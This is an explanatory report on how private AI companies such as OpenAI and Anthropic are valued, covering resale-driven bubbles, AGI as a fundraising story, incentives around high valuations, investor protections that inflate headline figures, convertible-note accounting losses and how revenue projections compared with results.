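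*Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2002, a draft of an article published in 2003) develops this idea into a full model. In the model, all investors see the same information, but each group trusts one part of it too much, so the groups keep disagreeing. Each buyer in turn acquires the right to resell. The extra $10 in the example persists only because pessimists can't bet against the share, and they can't bet against most private companies either. The premium grows when investors are more overconfident or the business is more uncertain.

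The prospect of resale can also push a price above what the story supports, even if the story doesn't grow. Buyers may pay more without believing in a larger outcome themselves if they expect someone else to be more hopeful later.

In a survey of this research, Scheinkman and Xiong (2004) emphasize that prices and trading volume rise together in their model. Staged financing has no such link, because a company's odds can improve without anyone selling a share. For private AI companies, the test would be whether valuations rise most when employees and early investors are selling the most shares. Rare trading would not rule out resale as an explanation, though, because in the 2002 model a trading tax of a little over 1% cuts trading sharply but shrinks the bubble by only about a tenth.

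The usual 180-day limit on insiders' sales after a stock-market listing allows a sharper test. In *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong show that a resale premium should shrink when the limit ends and many more shares become available, and they report that internet shares fell on those dates. Staged financing gives no reason for this drop, because everyone knows the date in advance and investors learn nothing from its arrival about whether the company will succeed.

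#### Artificial general intelligence as a fundraising story

In *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant (2024) argues that OpenAI's fundraising story was the prospect of AGI, which it used in place of a business plan. In 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". He said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return.

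Merchant finds that OpenAI used the term AGI most often at important moments in its fundraising. OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement described it as a non-profit and referred to "human-level AI". In April 2018 it published a charter that made AGI its central aim. It created a profit-making arm in March 2019, and that July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft under a headline about building AGI. The announcement compared such a system to a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach.

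This timing fits Merchant's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that OpenAI had to raise money and explain what it was for, because it had concluded by 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing power. Merchant also selected the events in the timeline and did not count how often OpenAI mentioned AGI when it was not raising money. The passages quoted from a 2016 agreement with Microsoft and a February 2018 announcement about new funders mention AI but not AGI. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had talked more about AGI before funding rounds, with no new model or sales to prompt it, and had then obtained higher prices than similar companies.

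Merchant's history also fits poorly with the claim that the story must keep growing. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and it is hard to promise investors much more than that. The company had no revenue at the time. The same definition was still on its website in November 2024, a month after investors had valued it at $157 billion. By then it was selling subscriptions to ChatGPT, which Merchant notes had been launched in language closer to that used for an ordinary consumer product. The most ambitious part of OpenAI's story thus came before most of the rise in its valuation, which happened once it had something to sell. The charter gives no market size, however, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's stated market grew between rounds.

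## Who gains from a higher valuation?

A higher valuation benefits nearly everyone who already owns shares in a company, at the expense of those about to buy them. Founders give up less of the company for each dollar they raise, employees hold more valuable shares, and earlier investors can report a gain without selling anything. All of them have a reason to promote an ambitious story about the company, whether or not it needs one to raise money. But a high valuation makes it harder to hire and to raise the valuation again.

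### Founders and companies

In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so it sold 7.9% of the company. In May, at a valuation of $965 billion, it raised $65 billion by selling 6.7%, which was more than twice the money for a smaller stake. Raising only $30 billion at the May valuation would have meant selling 3.1%.

Less dilution makes existing shareholders richer only if new investors overpay. For example, a company that is really worth $350 billion is worth $380 billion after it raises $30 billion.

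| | At a valuation of $380 billion | At a valuation of $965 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the company sold | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| True worth of the new investors' shares | $30 billion | $11.8 billion |
| True worth of everyone else's shares | $350 billion | $368.2 billion |

Earlier shareholders neither gain nor lose at the fair price, but at the higher price they gain $18.2 billion and the new investors lose the same amount. At either price, founders keep more of the votes if they sell fewer shares.

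A high share price also helps a company that buys other companies with its own shares, as xAI did when it bought X. A seller who wants $10 billion would receive 2.6% of a company valued at $380 billion, but only 1% of one valued at $965 billion. The advantage disappears if the seller's valuation is inflated too. When SpaceX merged with xAI, xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined value. Halving both companies' valuations would not have changed that split.

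AI companies need most of this money for computing. Each larger model costs more to train, and developers often have to reserve data centers years before they know what their models will earn. Anthropic's prospectus lists seven computing contracts worth a total of $630 billion, with suppliers including Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Tully. About 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Peterson cites an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over about a decade, or about $52 billion a year on average. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at an annual rate of $22 billion.

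These commitments are fixed in dollars, so the share price determines how much of the company Anthropic would have to sell to meet them. Raising $100 billion, roughly what Tully expected Anthropic to raise in its stock-market listing, would mean selling 22% of the company at February's pre-money valuation and 10% at May's. Anthropic doesn't need the money immediately. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was about $3.45 billion.

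The main disadvantage for founders comes later. A price that is too high now makes a down round more likely next time.

### Employees

Start-ups pay staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. An employee with options to buy 10,000 shares at $8 each has a paper gain of $120,000 when investors pay $20 a share. If the share price doubles to $40, the gain rises to $320,000, about 2.7 times as much.

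Staff can't spend this gain until they can sell their shares, so they benefit most from a high price when the company arranges a tender offer. OpenAI's staff received about $6.6 billion this way in October 2025. At the March valuation of $300 billion, the same stake would have sold for about $4 billion.

Employees who join after the price has risen need a much higher valuation to gain as much. Anthropic's share price rose roughly 12.5-fold between March 2025 and May 2026, so an employee who received $100,000 of shares at the start would have had about $1.25 million by the end. For someone hired in May 2026 to do as well, Anthropic's valuation would have to reach about $12 trillion, even if the company never issued another share. A gain of that size is much more plausible at a young rival valued at $1 billion, although its shares are also more likely to become worthless.

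Anthropic can make up the difference with cash or larger grants of shares, but larger grants dilute other shareholders' stakes. New options also carry more risk after a steep rise in valuation, because they are worth exercising only if the share price stays above their fixed exercise price.

### Venture funds

Venture fund managers usually start raising their next fund three to six years after the current one, when most of the current fund's companies are still unsold. Prospective investors must therefore rely partly on the current fund's net asset value, which includes the managers' estimate of what those companies are worth.

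A new funding round can raise that estimate. If a fund owns 10% of a start-up valued at $1 billion, and other investors then put in money at a pre-money valuation of $2 billion, the fund can report a holding of $200 million instead of $100 million, even though it has received no cash.

Reported gains strongly affect fundraising. *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (Barber and Yasuda, 2015 draft; published in 2017) covers more than 800 venture and buyout funds raised between 1993 and 2009. Buyout funds buy control of established companies, usually with borrowed money. Venture funds whose performance ranked in the top quarter among those from the same year raised a successor at 4.5 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter. Current performance mattered most for small or young firms and those with weak past results.

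#### Do managers inflate their valuations?

Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke, in *How Fair are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?*, used the full history of 761 fund investments by CalPERS, a pension fund for California's public employees. Managers usually valued their funds cautiously, understating later payouts by about 35% on average. But valuations were inflated while managers were raising a new fund, and the excess gradually disappeared afterwards. According to Primack (2013), in *Private equity's fundraising spin*, this finding came from a statistical analysis of 330 funds whose managers were known to be raising money.

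A peak during fundraising can also come from good timing. Managers may sell a successful company and then approach investors while the result is fresh. To separate good timing from inflation, Barber and Yasuda compared funds that had sold many of their holdings with funds that had sold few. The peaks were clearest among funds with many sales, which supports the timing explanation. But managers with little reputation and few sales also showed peaks, and they made larger and more frequent write-downs after fundraising ended, which good timing can't explain.

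Barber and Yasuda also calculated the returns of a hypothetical investor who bought a fund at its reported value and held it to the end. For buyout funds, buying during fundraising gave reliably worse returns than buying at other times. The estimates for venture funds, which back start-ups, pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant, so the evidence of inflated valuations is weaker for those funds.

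Another study examined individual deals and found no inflated valuations. *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), the author's summary of that study, attributes the peaks to the order in which managers invest. Strong early deals gain value well before fundraising. Managers then hurry to invest the remaining money in weaker deals, which lose value mostly after fundraising.

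Managers can also impress investors with a real sale at a poor price. Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, studied 433 stock-market listings and found that young venture firms took companies public at a younger age than established firms did. They timed the listings to come before or during their own fundraising. The shares also sold at a larger discount to their first market price. The young firms appear to have accepted a lower price to get a visible success.

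#### Do fund investors believe the valuations?

Inflating a valuation is useful only if someone believes it. Brown, Gredil and Kaplan tested this with 997 buyout funds and 1,074 venture funds in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (2016), a draft of an article published in 2019. They compared each fund's reported returns with the stock market's before and after the fund's managers raised their next fund. If the managers never raised one, they assumed the managers last tried about three years before the fund's final report.

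Managers who raised a successor fund continued to beat the market afterward, though by less. Among those who failed to raise one, reported returns rose around the time of the presumed last attempt and then fell below the market's. Funds whose performance later dropped were roughly 8 to 12 percentage points less likely to have raised a successor. Funds whose reported returns had recently risen were also less likely to raise one, but investors reacted better when the fund had paid out a lot of cash.

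Fund investors can check what managers report. Brown and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 fund investors, in which over 90% calculated managers' past performance themselves and 30% used their own estimates of what unsold holdings were worth. Brown and colleagues conclude that failing managers exaggerate their results because they have little reputation to lose, and that the best managers understate their results to protect their reputations.

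Brown and colleagues infer exaggeration from a later fall in returns but, as they acknowledge, some managers may have reported honestly and then had bad luck. They also argue that the methods of the other two fund-level studies can produce false patterns, because errors in reported values are linked to a fund's past cash flows. Still, Barber and Yasuda agree with Brown and colleagues that the managers most likely to inflate values are those who badly need a new fund and have little else to show.

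These funds predate the AI boom, and their managers estimated many of the values themselves. A fund that owns shares in Anthropic can use the price investors paid a few months ago, so its manager has less freedom to make up a value. But the fund can influence the next price by joining the next round. The fund in the earlier example, which owns 10% of a $1 billion start-up, could put $10 million into a $200 million round at a pre-money valuation of $2 billion. It would then report a gain of $100 million on its old shares, so it might agree to a price it considered too high.

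### Suppliers that invest

Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Amazon, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic, rents computing to it and takes a cut of its cloud sales. Cloud companies invested $15 billion in Anthropic's May 2026 round. Anthropic paid Amazon and Google $351 million for cloud sales in 2025, and has committed to spend far more on computing from Amazon and other suppliers.

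Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which uses the money to rent computing from the cloud company. Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of 39% in the third quarter of 2026, with a profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, according to Amazon (2026). At that margin, the cloud company would earn an operating profit of $3.9 billion on the rental, so the shares would effectively cost it $6.1 billion.

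The supplier could therefore pay $10 billion for shares worth $6.1 billion and still break even, while an ordinary investor would lose $3.9 billion at the same price, so a round led by suppliers is weaker evidence of what a company is worth. This argument depends on the investment bringing in business the supplier wouldn't otherwise have had. If the supplier could have rented the same chips to someone else at the same price, it gains nothing by overpaying.

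The customer's own sales can still be real under this arrangement. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its computing costs, and its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of the year. At that time, it could pay its computing bills with money from customers. The larger risk is in the contracts for future years, which assume much higher sales.

#### Gains on paper

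Suppliers also report a profit when the valuation of a company they own shares in goes up. The figures below are before tax.

| | Quarter | Gain or loss | Source of the gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July to September 2025 | $9.5 billion gain | Anthropic |
| Amazon | April to June 2026 | $53.4 billion gain | mainly Anthropic |
| Alphabet | July to September 2025 | $10.7 billion gain | all shareholdings |
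| Alphabet | April to June 2026 | $99.0 billion gain | holdings including SpaceX and Anthropic |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $8.7 billion loss | all shareholdings |

Amazon's gain in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly twice its operating income of $27.5 billion, according to Amazon (2026). Both of Amazon's gains in the table came in quarters when Anthropic had just completed a funding round. The figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

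None of this is cash. In the year to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in, counting what it spent on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. The rise in Anthropic's price also produced a loss in Anthropic's own accounts. It had issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, the amount Anthropic owed the lenders also rose. This accounted for most of its $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026, according to Tully. Excluding that and several other non-cash costs, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

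Paper gains can also reverse. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had put $54.6 billion into OpenAI by the end of September 2026, according to *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (观点新媒体, 2026). The headline's total of $64.6 billion may include a later payment. SoftBank lost 1.1 trillion yen ($7 billion) in the three months to September, after a profit of 2.5 trillion yen a year earlier. *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) links the loss to worries about SoftBank's AI investments.

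#### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was more concerned that trouble at one company could spread to others than that valuations were inflated. If investors became less optimistic about an AI developer, it would raise less money and might struggle to pay for computing it had reserved. A supplier that had invested in the developer would then lose sales while its stake fell in value, and a non-cancellable contract would offer little protection if the developer couldn't pay.

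Debt makes the problem larger. *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Dow Jones Newswires, 2026) reports that the Bank expected the biggest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount. The Bank put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Some of these commitments are guarantees to separate companies set up to own data centers, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who would bear a loss. The danger had not yet materialized on a large scale. AI share prices swung sharply that month, but the effects on other markets were limited.

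### Who prefers a lower price?

New investors gain most directly from a low price. The $65 billion that bought 6.7% of Anthropic in May 2026 would have bought 9.3% at a post-money valuation of $700 billion. Once the round closes, the same investors want the next price to be as high as possible.

Existing shareholders who buy more shares have interests on both sides. An investor with 10% of a company who supplies 10% of the new money will own 10% afterward at any price. It does better with a low price if it supplies more than 10%, and with a high price if it supplies less. The venture fund that put $10 million into a $200 million round supplied only 5% of the money, so a high price suited it. Even an early backer can bargain hard for a low price when it is making a large new investment.

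Investors who can't get a lower price may bargain for contract protections instead. They may also decide that missing the round would be worse than overpaying, especially if other funds want their place.

A company may accept less than the highest offer because it prefers a particular investor, wants to leave room for the next price rise, or needs shares that still look attractive to recruits. Companies have little reason to publicize the bids they reject, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Anthropic's planned listing isn't a clear example. Its target of up to $1.4 trillion was well below the $2 trillion that several investors had expected, but expecting that valuation isn't the same as offering to invest at it, and Anthropic may have found that investors would not pay more.

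## How do deal terms affect the headline figure?

An investor who can't negotiate a lower share price can ask for protection against losses instead, and will pay more for a share that has it. The headline valuation applies that higher price to every share in the company, including those without the protection. Gornall and Strebulaev studied 135 American companies and estimated that their headline valuations were on average 48% too high, mostly for this reason.

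### The right to be repaid first

A liquidation preference entitles an investor to a fixed sum, usually the amount invested, before ordinary shareholders receive anything from a sale or closure of the company. The investor can instead convert its preferred shares into ordinary ones and take its percentage of the proceeds, and will do so if that pays more.

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a company and has this right. The headline valuation is $1 billion. The company has 100 million shares, so the investor owns 10 million, bought at $10 each. Founders and staff own the other 90 million, which are all ordinary shares.

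| Company sells for | Investor receives | Ordinary shareholders receive | Per ordinary share | Per share if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $100 million (repaid) | $100 million | $1.11 | $2 |
| $500 million | $100 million (repaid) | $400 million | $4.44 | $5 |
| $2 billion | $200 million (converts) | $1.8 billion | $20 | $20 |

If the company sells for less than $1 billion, the investor does better by taking its money back, which leaves less for the ordinary shareholders. An ordinary share never pays more than the investor's share and sometimes pays much less. So if the investor's share was worth $10 on the day of the deal, an ordinary share must have been worth less, unless a sale below $1 billion was impossible.

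To see how much less, suppose the three sale prices are equally likely. The investor receives $133 million on average and has paid $100 million, so it values each expected dollar at 75 cents, to allow for time and risk. At the same rate, the ordinary shareholders' average of $767 million is worth $575 million today, or $6.39 a share. The whole company is then worth $675 million, and the headline figure is 48% too high. (The match with the study's average is an accident of the numbers chosen.)

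Seniority is the order in which investors collect their preferences. If a company owes two investors $100 million each and sells for $150 million, ordinary shareholders get nothing. The two investors get $75 million each if they rank equally, but if the newer investor ranks first, it gets $100 million and the other gets $50 million.

An IPO ratchet protects an investor when a company lists on the stock market. Preferred shares usually convert automatically at that point and lose their liquidation preference. If the company in the example listed at a total value of $500 million, the investor's converted shares would be worth $50 million. A ratchet that guarantees the investor its money back would give it extra shares until its holding was worth $100 million, which would cut everyone else's holdings from $450 million to $400 million. Anti-dilution clauses do something similar when a later private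 round sells shares at a lower price.

The investors who bought Square shares at $15.46 in 2014 had all three protections. They ranked ahead of everyone else and were due at least $15.46 a share in a sale and $18.56 in a listing. Square went public a year later at $9, so the investors received $93 million of extra shares. Many Square employees had received options around the time of the 2014 round to buy ordinary shares at $9.11. Each option appeared to offer a gain of about $6.35 based on the investors' price of $15.46, but offered none at the listing price.

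### How Gornall and Strebulaev measured the overstatement

Every company in the study had raised venture capital at a headline valuation above $1 billion. Lawyers and law students read each company's certificate of incorporation, the charter that sets out what the company owes each class of shareholder. The average company had eight classes of share.

The method assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares, and solves for the value of the whole company. For a new investor with a simple liquidation preference, and no other preferred shareholders, the equations are:

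```
payout in a sale    = the larger of (I ÷ P) × X and the smaller of I and X
payout in a listing = (I ÷ P) × X
I = average of [ payout ÷ e^(r × T) ] over all possible X and T
```

I is the money invested, P is the headline valuation, X is the company's value when it is sold or listed, and T is the number of years until then, which averages four. Until the sale or listing, the company's value fluctuates with a volatility of 90% a year. As is standard in pricing options, it grows on average at the risk-free interest rate r, here 2.5%, which is also the discount rate. The fair value is the company value today that makes the average discounted payout equal I.

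The table shows results from the 2017 draft of Gornall and Strebulaev's study for a hypothetical company that raises $100 million at a headline valuation of $1 billion. The company had previously raised $50 million.

| Terms of the new shares | Fair value overstated by |
|---|---|
| Money back in a sale, ranking equally with earlier investors | 30% |
| The same, but ranking ahead of them | 36% |
| Money back in a listing as well | 56% |
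| A guaranteed 25% gain in a listing | 75% |
| Twice the money back in a sale | 94% |

In the final version of their paper, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 15% of the real companies had guaranteed their newest investors a return in a listing, 24% had let them block a listing at a low price, and 30% had ranked them ahead of all other shareholders. Fourteen of the 135 headline valuations were more than twice the fair value, and 65 companies were worth less than $1 billion after the correction. In the 2017 draft, the average overstatement was 50%, the median was 37%, and the range was 5% to 250%. Uber, whose newest investors had few special rights, was overvalued by 12%. Square was overvalued by 171%, with a headline valuation of $6 billion and a fair value of $2.2 billion.

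Generous terms for investors can raise the headline price even while a company is doing worse. In August 2008, during a financial crisis and after several failed launches, SpaceX sold shares at $3.88 each, up from $3.00 the year before. It promised the buyers that if the company was sold, they would get twice their money back before anyone else was paid. The headline valuation rose by 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the fair value fell by 67%. A higher price therefore requires higher expectations only if the terms stay the same, so even the weak version of the claim that each round needs a larger story doesn't always hold.

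### Objections to the estimate

Several of the assumptions are questionable. A volatility of 90% may be too high for large companies. Later investors sometimes force earlier ones to give up their protections, and investors may be unable to block a listing that costs them money. To address this, Gornall and Strebulaev change one assumption at a time and recalculate the median.

| Changed assumption | Median overstatement |
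|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Volatility of 50% instead of 90% | 34% |
| No shares set aside for future staff options | 30% |
| Investors lose their protections a quarter of the time | 28% |
| Investors never block a listing | 27% |
| Debt makes up 10% of the company's financing | 25% |
| Ordinary shareholders always choose between a sale and a listing | 23% |

The overstatement remains in every test, but the tests don't show how small it would be if several objections were right at once. About 7 of the 37 points come from counting shares that the company has set aside for future staff options and that nobody owns yet, not from investor protections.

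According to the study's draft, even professionals treat a headline valuation as a value, so it can mislead people even if it is only a convention. Most mutual funds report all their shares in a start-up at the newest price, whatever the class. The fund manager John Hancock, for example, reported its ordinary and preferred shares in the betting company DraftKings at the same price, although the preferred shares were worth 35% more by the study's estimate.

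The researchers intended their fair values to be "better proxies for expected value at exit" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Of the 135 companies, 44 had since gone public, been acquired or closed. The average overstatement was 79% for the worst-performing fifth and 43% for the best-performing fifth. This only partly supports the fair values, because struggling companies may have to offer generous terms, so the terms could indicate trouble even if the fair values were wrong.

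The method can't detect whether the newest investors overpaid for their own shares. If they did, the "fair value" is too high as well.

### Promised money in the AI rounds

The 48% average is a poor guide to OpenAI or Anthropic. The sample predates the AI boom, and Uber's 12% suggests that companies in great demand concede much less to investors. Deal terms could still distort comparisons between rounds. According to Peterson, SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's preferred shares at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The previous valuation, $500 billion, came from a sale by staff, who typically hold ordinary shares. If the preferred shares were worth 10% more than the ordinary ones, the like-for-like rise was 33%, rather than the 46% the headline figures imply.

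Committed capital is money that investors have promised, and paid-in capital is money the company has received. A headline valuation counts both. OpenAI's $852 billion, for example, includes the $35 billion that Amazon had promised only on certain conditions.

A conditional promise can also affect the share price. If the price of Amazon's later shares was fixed in advance, Amazon would buy them at the old price if the news was good and keep its cash if it wasn't. That right is valuable, so an investor might accept a higher headline price to get it. SoftBank may be paying in instalments, which would explain the $10 billion gap between the two totals reported for its investment in OpenAI.

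Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, so adding up its funding announcements could count that money twice. Still, Anthropic has received most of its funding. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand.

Some of Anthropic's other financing is conditional. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's money also depends on milestones, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and several of the prices at which investors can convert their holdings into shares, so outsiders can't work out what these terms are worth. The chip company Broadcom has committed another $42 billion by agreeing to accept interest-bearing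 notes in place of rent for chips, so Anthropic will never receive that money as cash. The notes are debt, so they aren't evidence of what anyone would pay for Anthropic's shares.

### Why Anthropic's rising price produced a loss

A convertible note, like the preferred shares in the example, lets its holder choose between repayment and a stake in the company. Amazon bought $8 billion of these notes from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

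Anthropic records the notes as debt at their estimated current value. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that converts into 100 million shares, and its share price then rises from $10 to $50. The lender can now claim shares worth $5 billion. The company records a $4 billion loss, although it has paid nothing and still owes the same 100 million shares.

The notes accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, while its operating loss was $693 million, according to Nolan. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that a $34 billion accounting charge made up most of a $42 billion loss in 2025.

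The share price gives a rough check on the size of the charge. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that at the end of September, Anthropic valued its outstanding notes, all held by Amazon, at $130.5 billion, or $70.91 a share. That implies about 1.84 billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.84 billion to the recorded loss. The May round priced a share at $58.90, adjusted for a later split, and the step-up implies a February price of about $25. If the notes then covered the same number of shares, that $34 rise alone would have produced a loss of about $63 billion.

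The charge for the first nine months of the year was $94.3 billion, including about $22 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic announced no funding round in that quarter, but it was preparing to go public. The company attributed the charges to "increases in our enterprise valuation".

Amazon valued the same notes on the same date at $146.2 billion, or $79.44 a share. It recorded its preferred shares in Anthropic at only $56.40 each because it used the last observed price for those. The two companies' accounts gave three values for an Anthropic share on one day, and only the lowest was close to the $58.90 that investors had paid in the May round.

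The notes are costly to other shareholders because Amazon gets its shares for much less than recent buyers paid, but Anthropic accepted that cost when it agreed to the conversion terms. Conversion removes the debt without using any cash, and Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted in practice.

### What a stock-market listing changes

In most listings, preferred shares convert automatically into ordinary shares, even if this leaves their owners worse off. Liquidation preferences and seniority end, and the company settles any ratchet by issuing extra shares. Multiplying the share price by the number of shares then gives a true market value. In the 2017 draft, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 94 of the 135 companies had exempted some investors from automatic conversion in a poor listing, but the median exemption applied only to listings below 24% of the last headline valuation.

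A listed company may still have several classes of shares. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (November 17, 2026), Class A and Class N shares differ only in voting and conversion rights, so the company's market value should include both. It should exclude three other classes, which have no claim on the company's profits or assets.

The filing gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, 19% to 32% above the May price of $58.90. If the May investors paid a fair price for their preferred shares, an ordinary share was worth $58.90 at most then, so ordinary shareholders would gain at least 19% at the bottom of the expected range and at least 32% at the top. Comparing total valuations would be less accurate, because the company planned to sell new shares worth about $59 billion at the middle of the range.

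A private company's headline valuation is directly comparable with a listed company's market value if the newest shares have no special protection. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, sold investors unprotected shares before it went public. A valuation based on a tender offer for ordinary shares is also nearly comparable, though it may undervalue any preferred shares. When investors buy protected shares, as SoftBank did at OpenAI, the headline figure is an upper limit on what the company is worth at the price they paid. Comparing the headline figure with a listed company's market value also requires subtracting any money that investors have promised but not yet paid.

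## Have AI companies met their revenue projections?

OpenAI has taken in more revenue than it projected when it was raising money in 2022 and 2024. But by late 2026 it was about 20% behind its internal plan and using far more cash than it had forecast. Anthropic brought in more cash than it spent in the first nine months of 2026, although a year earlier it hadn't expected to break even until 2028. Both companies' largest projections are for 2028 to 2030, so nobody can check them yet.

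### Projections and results

The error in the table is actual revenue minus projected revenue, as a percentage of the projection. An error of +100% means revenue was twice the projection. The table lists OpenAI's internal target separately because a company can set its staff a harder goal than the forecast it gives investors.

| Projection made | For | Projected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
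| **OpenAI, company forecasts** | | | | |
| December 2022 | 2023 revenue | $200 million | about $1 billion | about +400% |
| December 2022 | 2024 revenue | $1 billion | $3.7 billion | +270% |
| September 2024 | 2025 revenue | $11.6 billion | $13.07 billion | +13% |
| early 2025 | 2025 revenue | $12.7 billion | $13.07 billion | +3% |
| September 2024 | 2026 revenue | $25.6 billion | about $35 billion (expected) | +37% |
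| July 2026 | 2026 revenue | about $36 billion | about $35 billion (expected) | −3% |
| **OpenAI, internal target** | | | | |
| date unknown | run rate, end of November 2026 | about $62.5 billion (implied) | about $50 billion | −20% |
| **Anthropic, forecast to investors** | | | | |
| 2026 | run rate, end of July 2026 | above $50 billion | probably about $60 billion | probably met |

The two oldest projections come from *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022), a Reuters report based on three people who knew about OpenAI's pitch to investors. The 2025 figure comes from *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024), a New York Times report based on documents that OpenAI was showing to potential investors in September 2024. The 2026 figure of $25.6 billion was in an investor presentation seen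 by The Information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets ambitious revenue target of $25 billion in two years*. Quartz relayed a Bloomberg report of the increase to $12.7 billion. The July 2026 forecast comes from a presentation for a computing deal. The Financial Times obtained the presentation, and Stan (2026) summarized it in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

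The 2024 and 2025 results are the most reliable because they come from audited accounts. Zitron (2026) published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them independently. The 2023 result is a rounder figure from The Decoder. The 2026 result is OpenAI's own forecast with a month of the year left, which Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

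Anthropic's annualized revenue is estimated at around $60 billion at the end of July. This assumes steady growth between the second quarter, when it averaged about $46 billion, and the third, when it averaged about $67 billion.

### Why the first projections were so low

When Reuters published OpenAI's first projections, ChatGPT was free and had been available for only a few weeks. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was $28 million, according to Fortune (2023), so even the $200 million projected for 2023 meant sevenfold growth. Some large venture capital firms had declined to invest in 2022 because they doubted that OpenAI could justify a higher valuation. By August 2023 the company was taking in about $80 million a month, enough to reach the full-year projection in two and a half months.

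Investors who did buy at the time got a much better price than the projection implied. A share sale had recently valued OpenAI at $20 billion, which was 20 times its projected revenue for 2024 but only 5.4 times its actual revenue that year.

An error of several hundred percent shows how little anyone, including OpenAI, knew about the demand for chatbots. It isn't evidence that the company forecasts cautiously. By September 2024 OpenAI had a longer sales record to work from, and its projections were much closer. It expected revenue to grow 3.1-fold in 2025, and revenue grew 3.5-fold.

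Some of the 2025 revenue may have come from OpenAI's own investors. SoftBank paid the company $867 million that year and Microsoft paid $303 million, according to Zitron. If all of that money counted as revenue, it made up 9% of the total. Without it, OpenAI would have had $11.9 billion in revenue, still slightly above its 2024 projection, which may itself have included some sales to investors.

A company can also meet its total revenue projection with a different mix of sales than it planned. The Decoder reported that in 2025 OpenAI expected AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, to bring in $3 billion that year and $29 billion in 2029. The audited figures that Zitron published include only total revenue, so they don't show whether it came from agents or ordinary subscriptions.

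### Internal targets and the late-2026 shortfall

OpenAI's record looks worse against its own goals. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that the company had missed several monthly sales targets that year after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*, 2026). ChatGPT had also missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Capital Brief also reported a missed yearly revenue target, which may have applied only to ChatGPT. OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait".

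Despite these misses, the year was not bad by the standard of earlier forecasts. OpenAI's December estimate of $35 billion for 2026 was about 16% above a previous forecast (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*), which implies that the company had once expected about $30 billion.

In December the Journal, again citing unnamed sources, reported a larger shortfall. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal forecast. Forlini (2026) relays the report in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. Some early testers had publicly said they disliked it. OpenAI replied that its business was growing rapidly and that the run rate of its sales to companies had doubled in the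 third quarter, but it declined to explain how it calculates a run rate.

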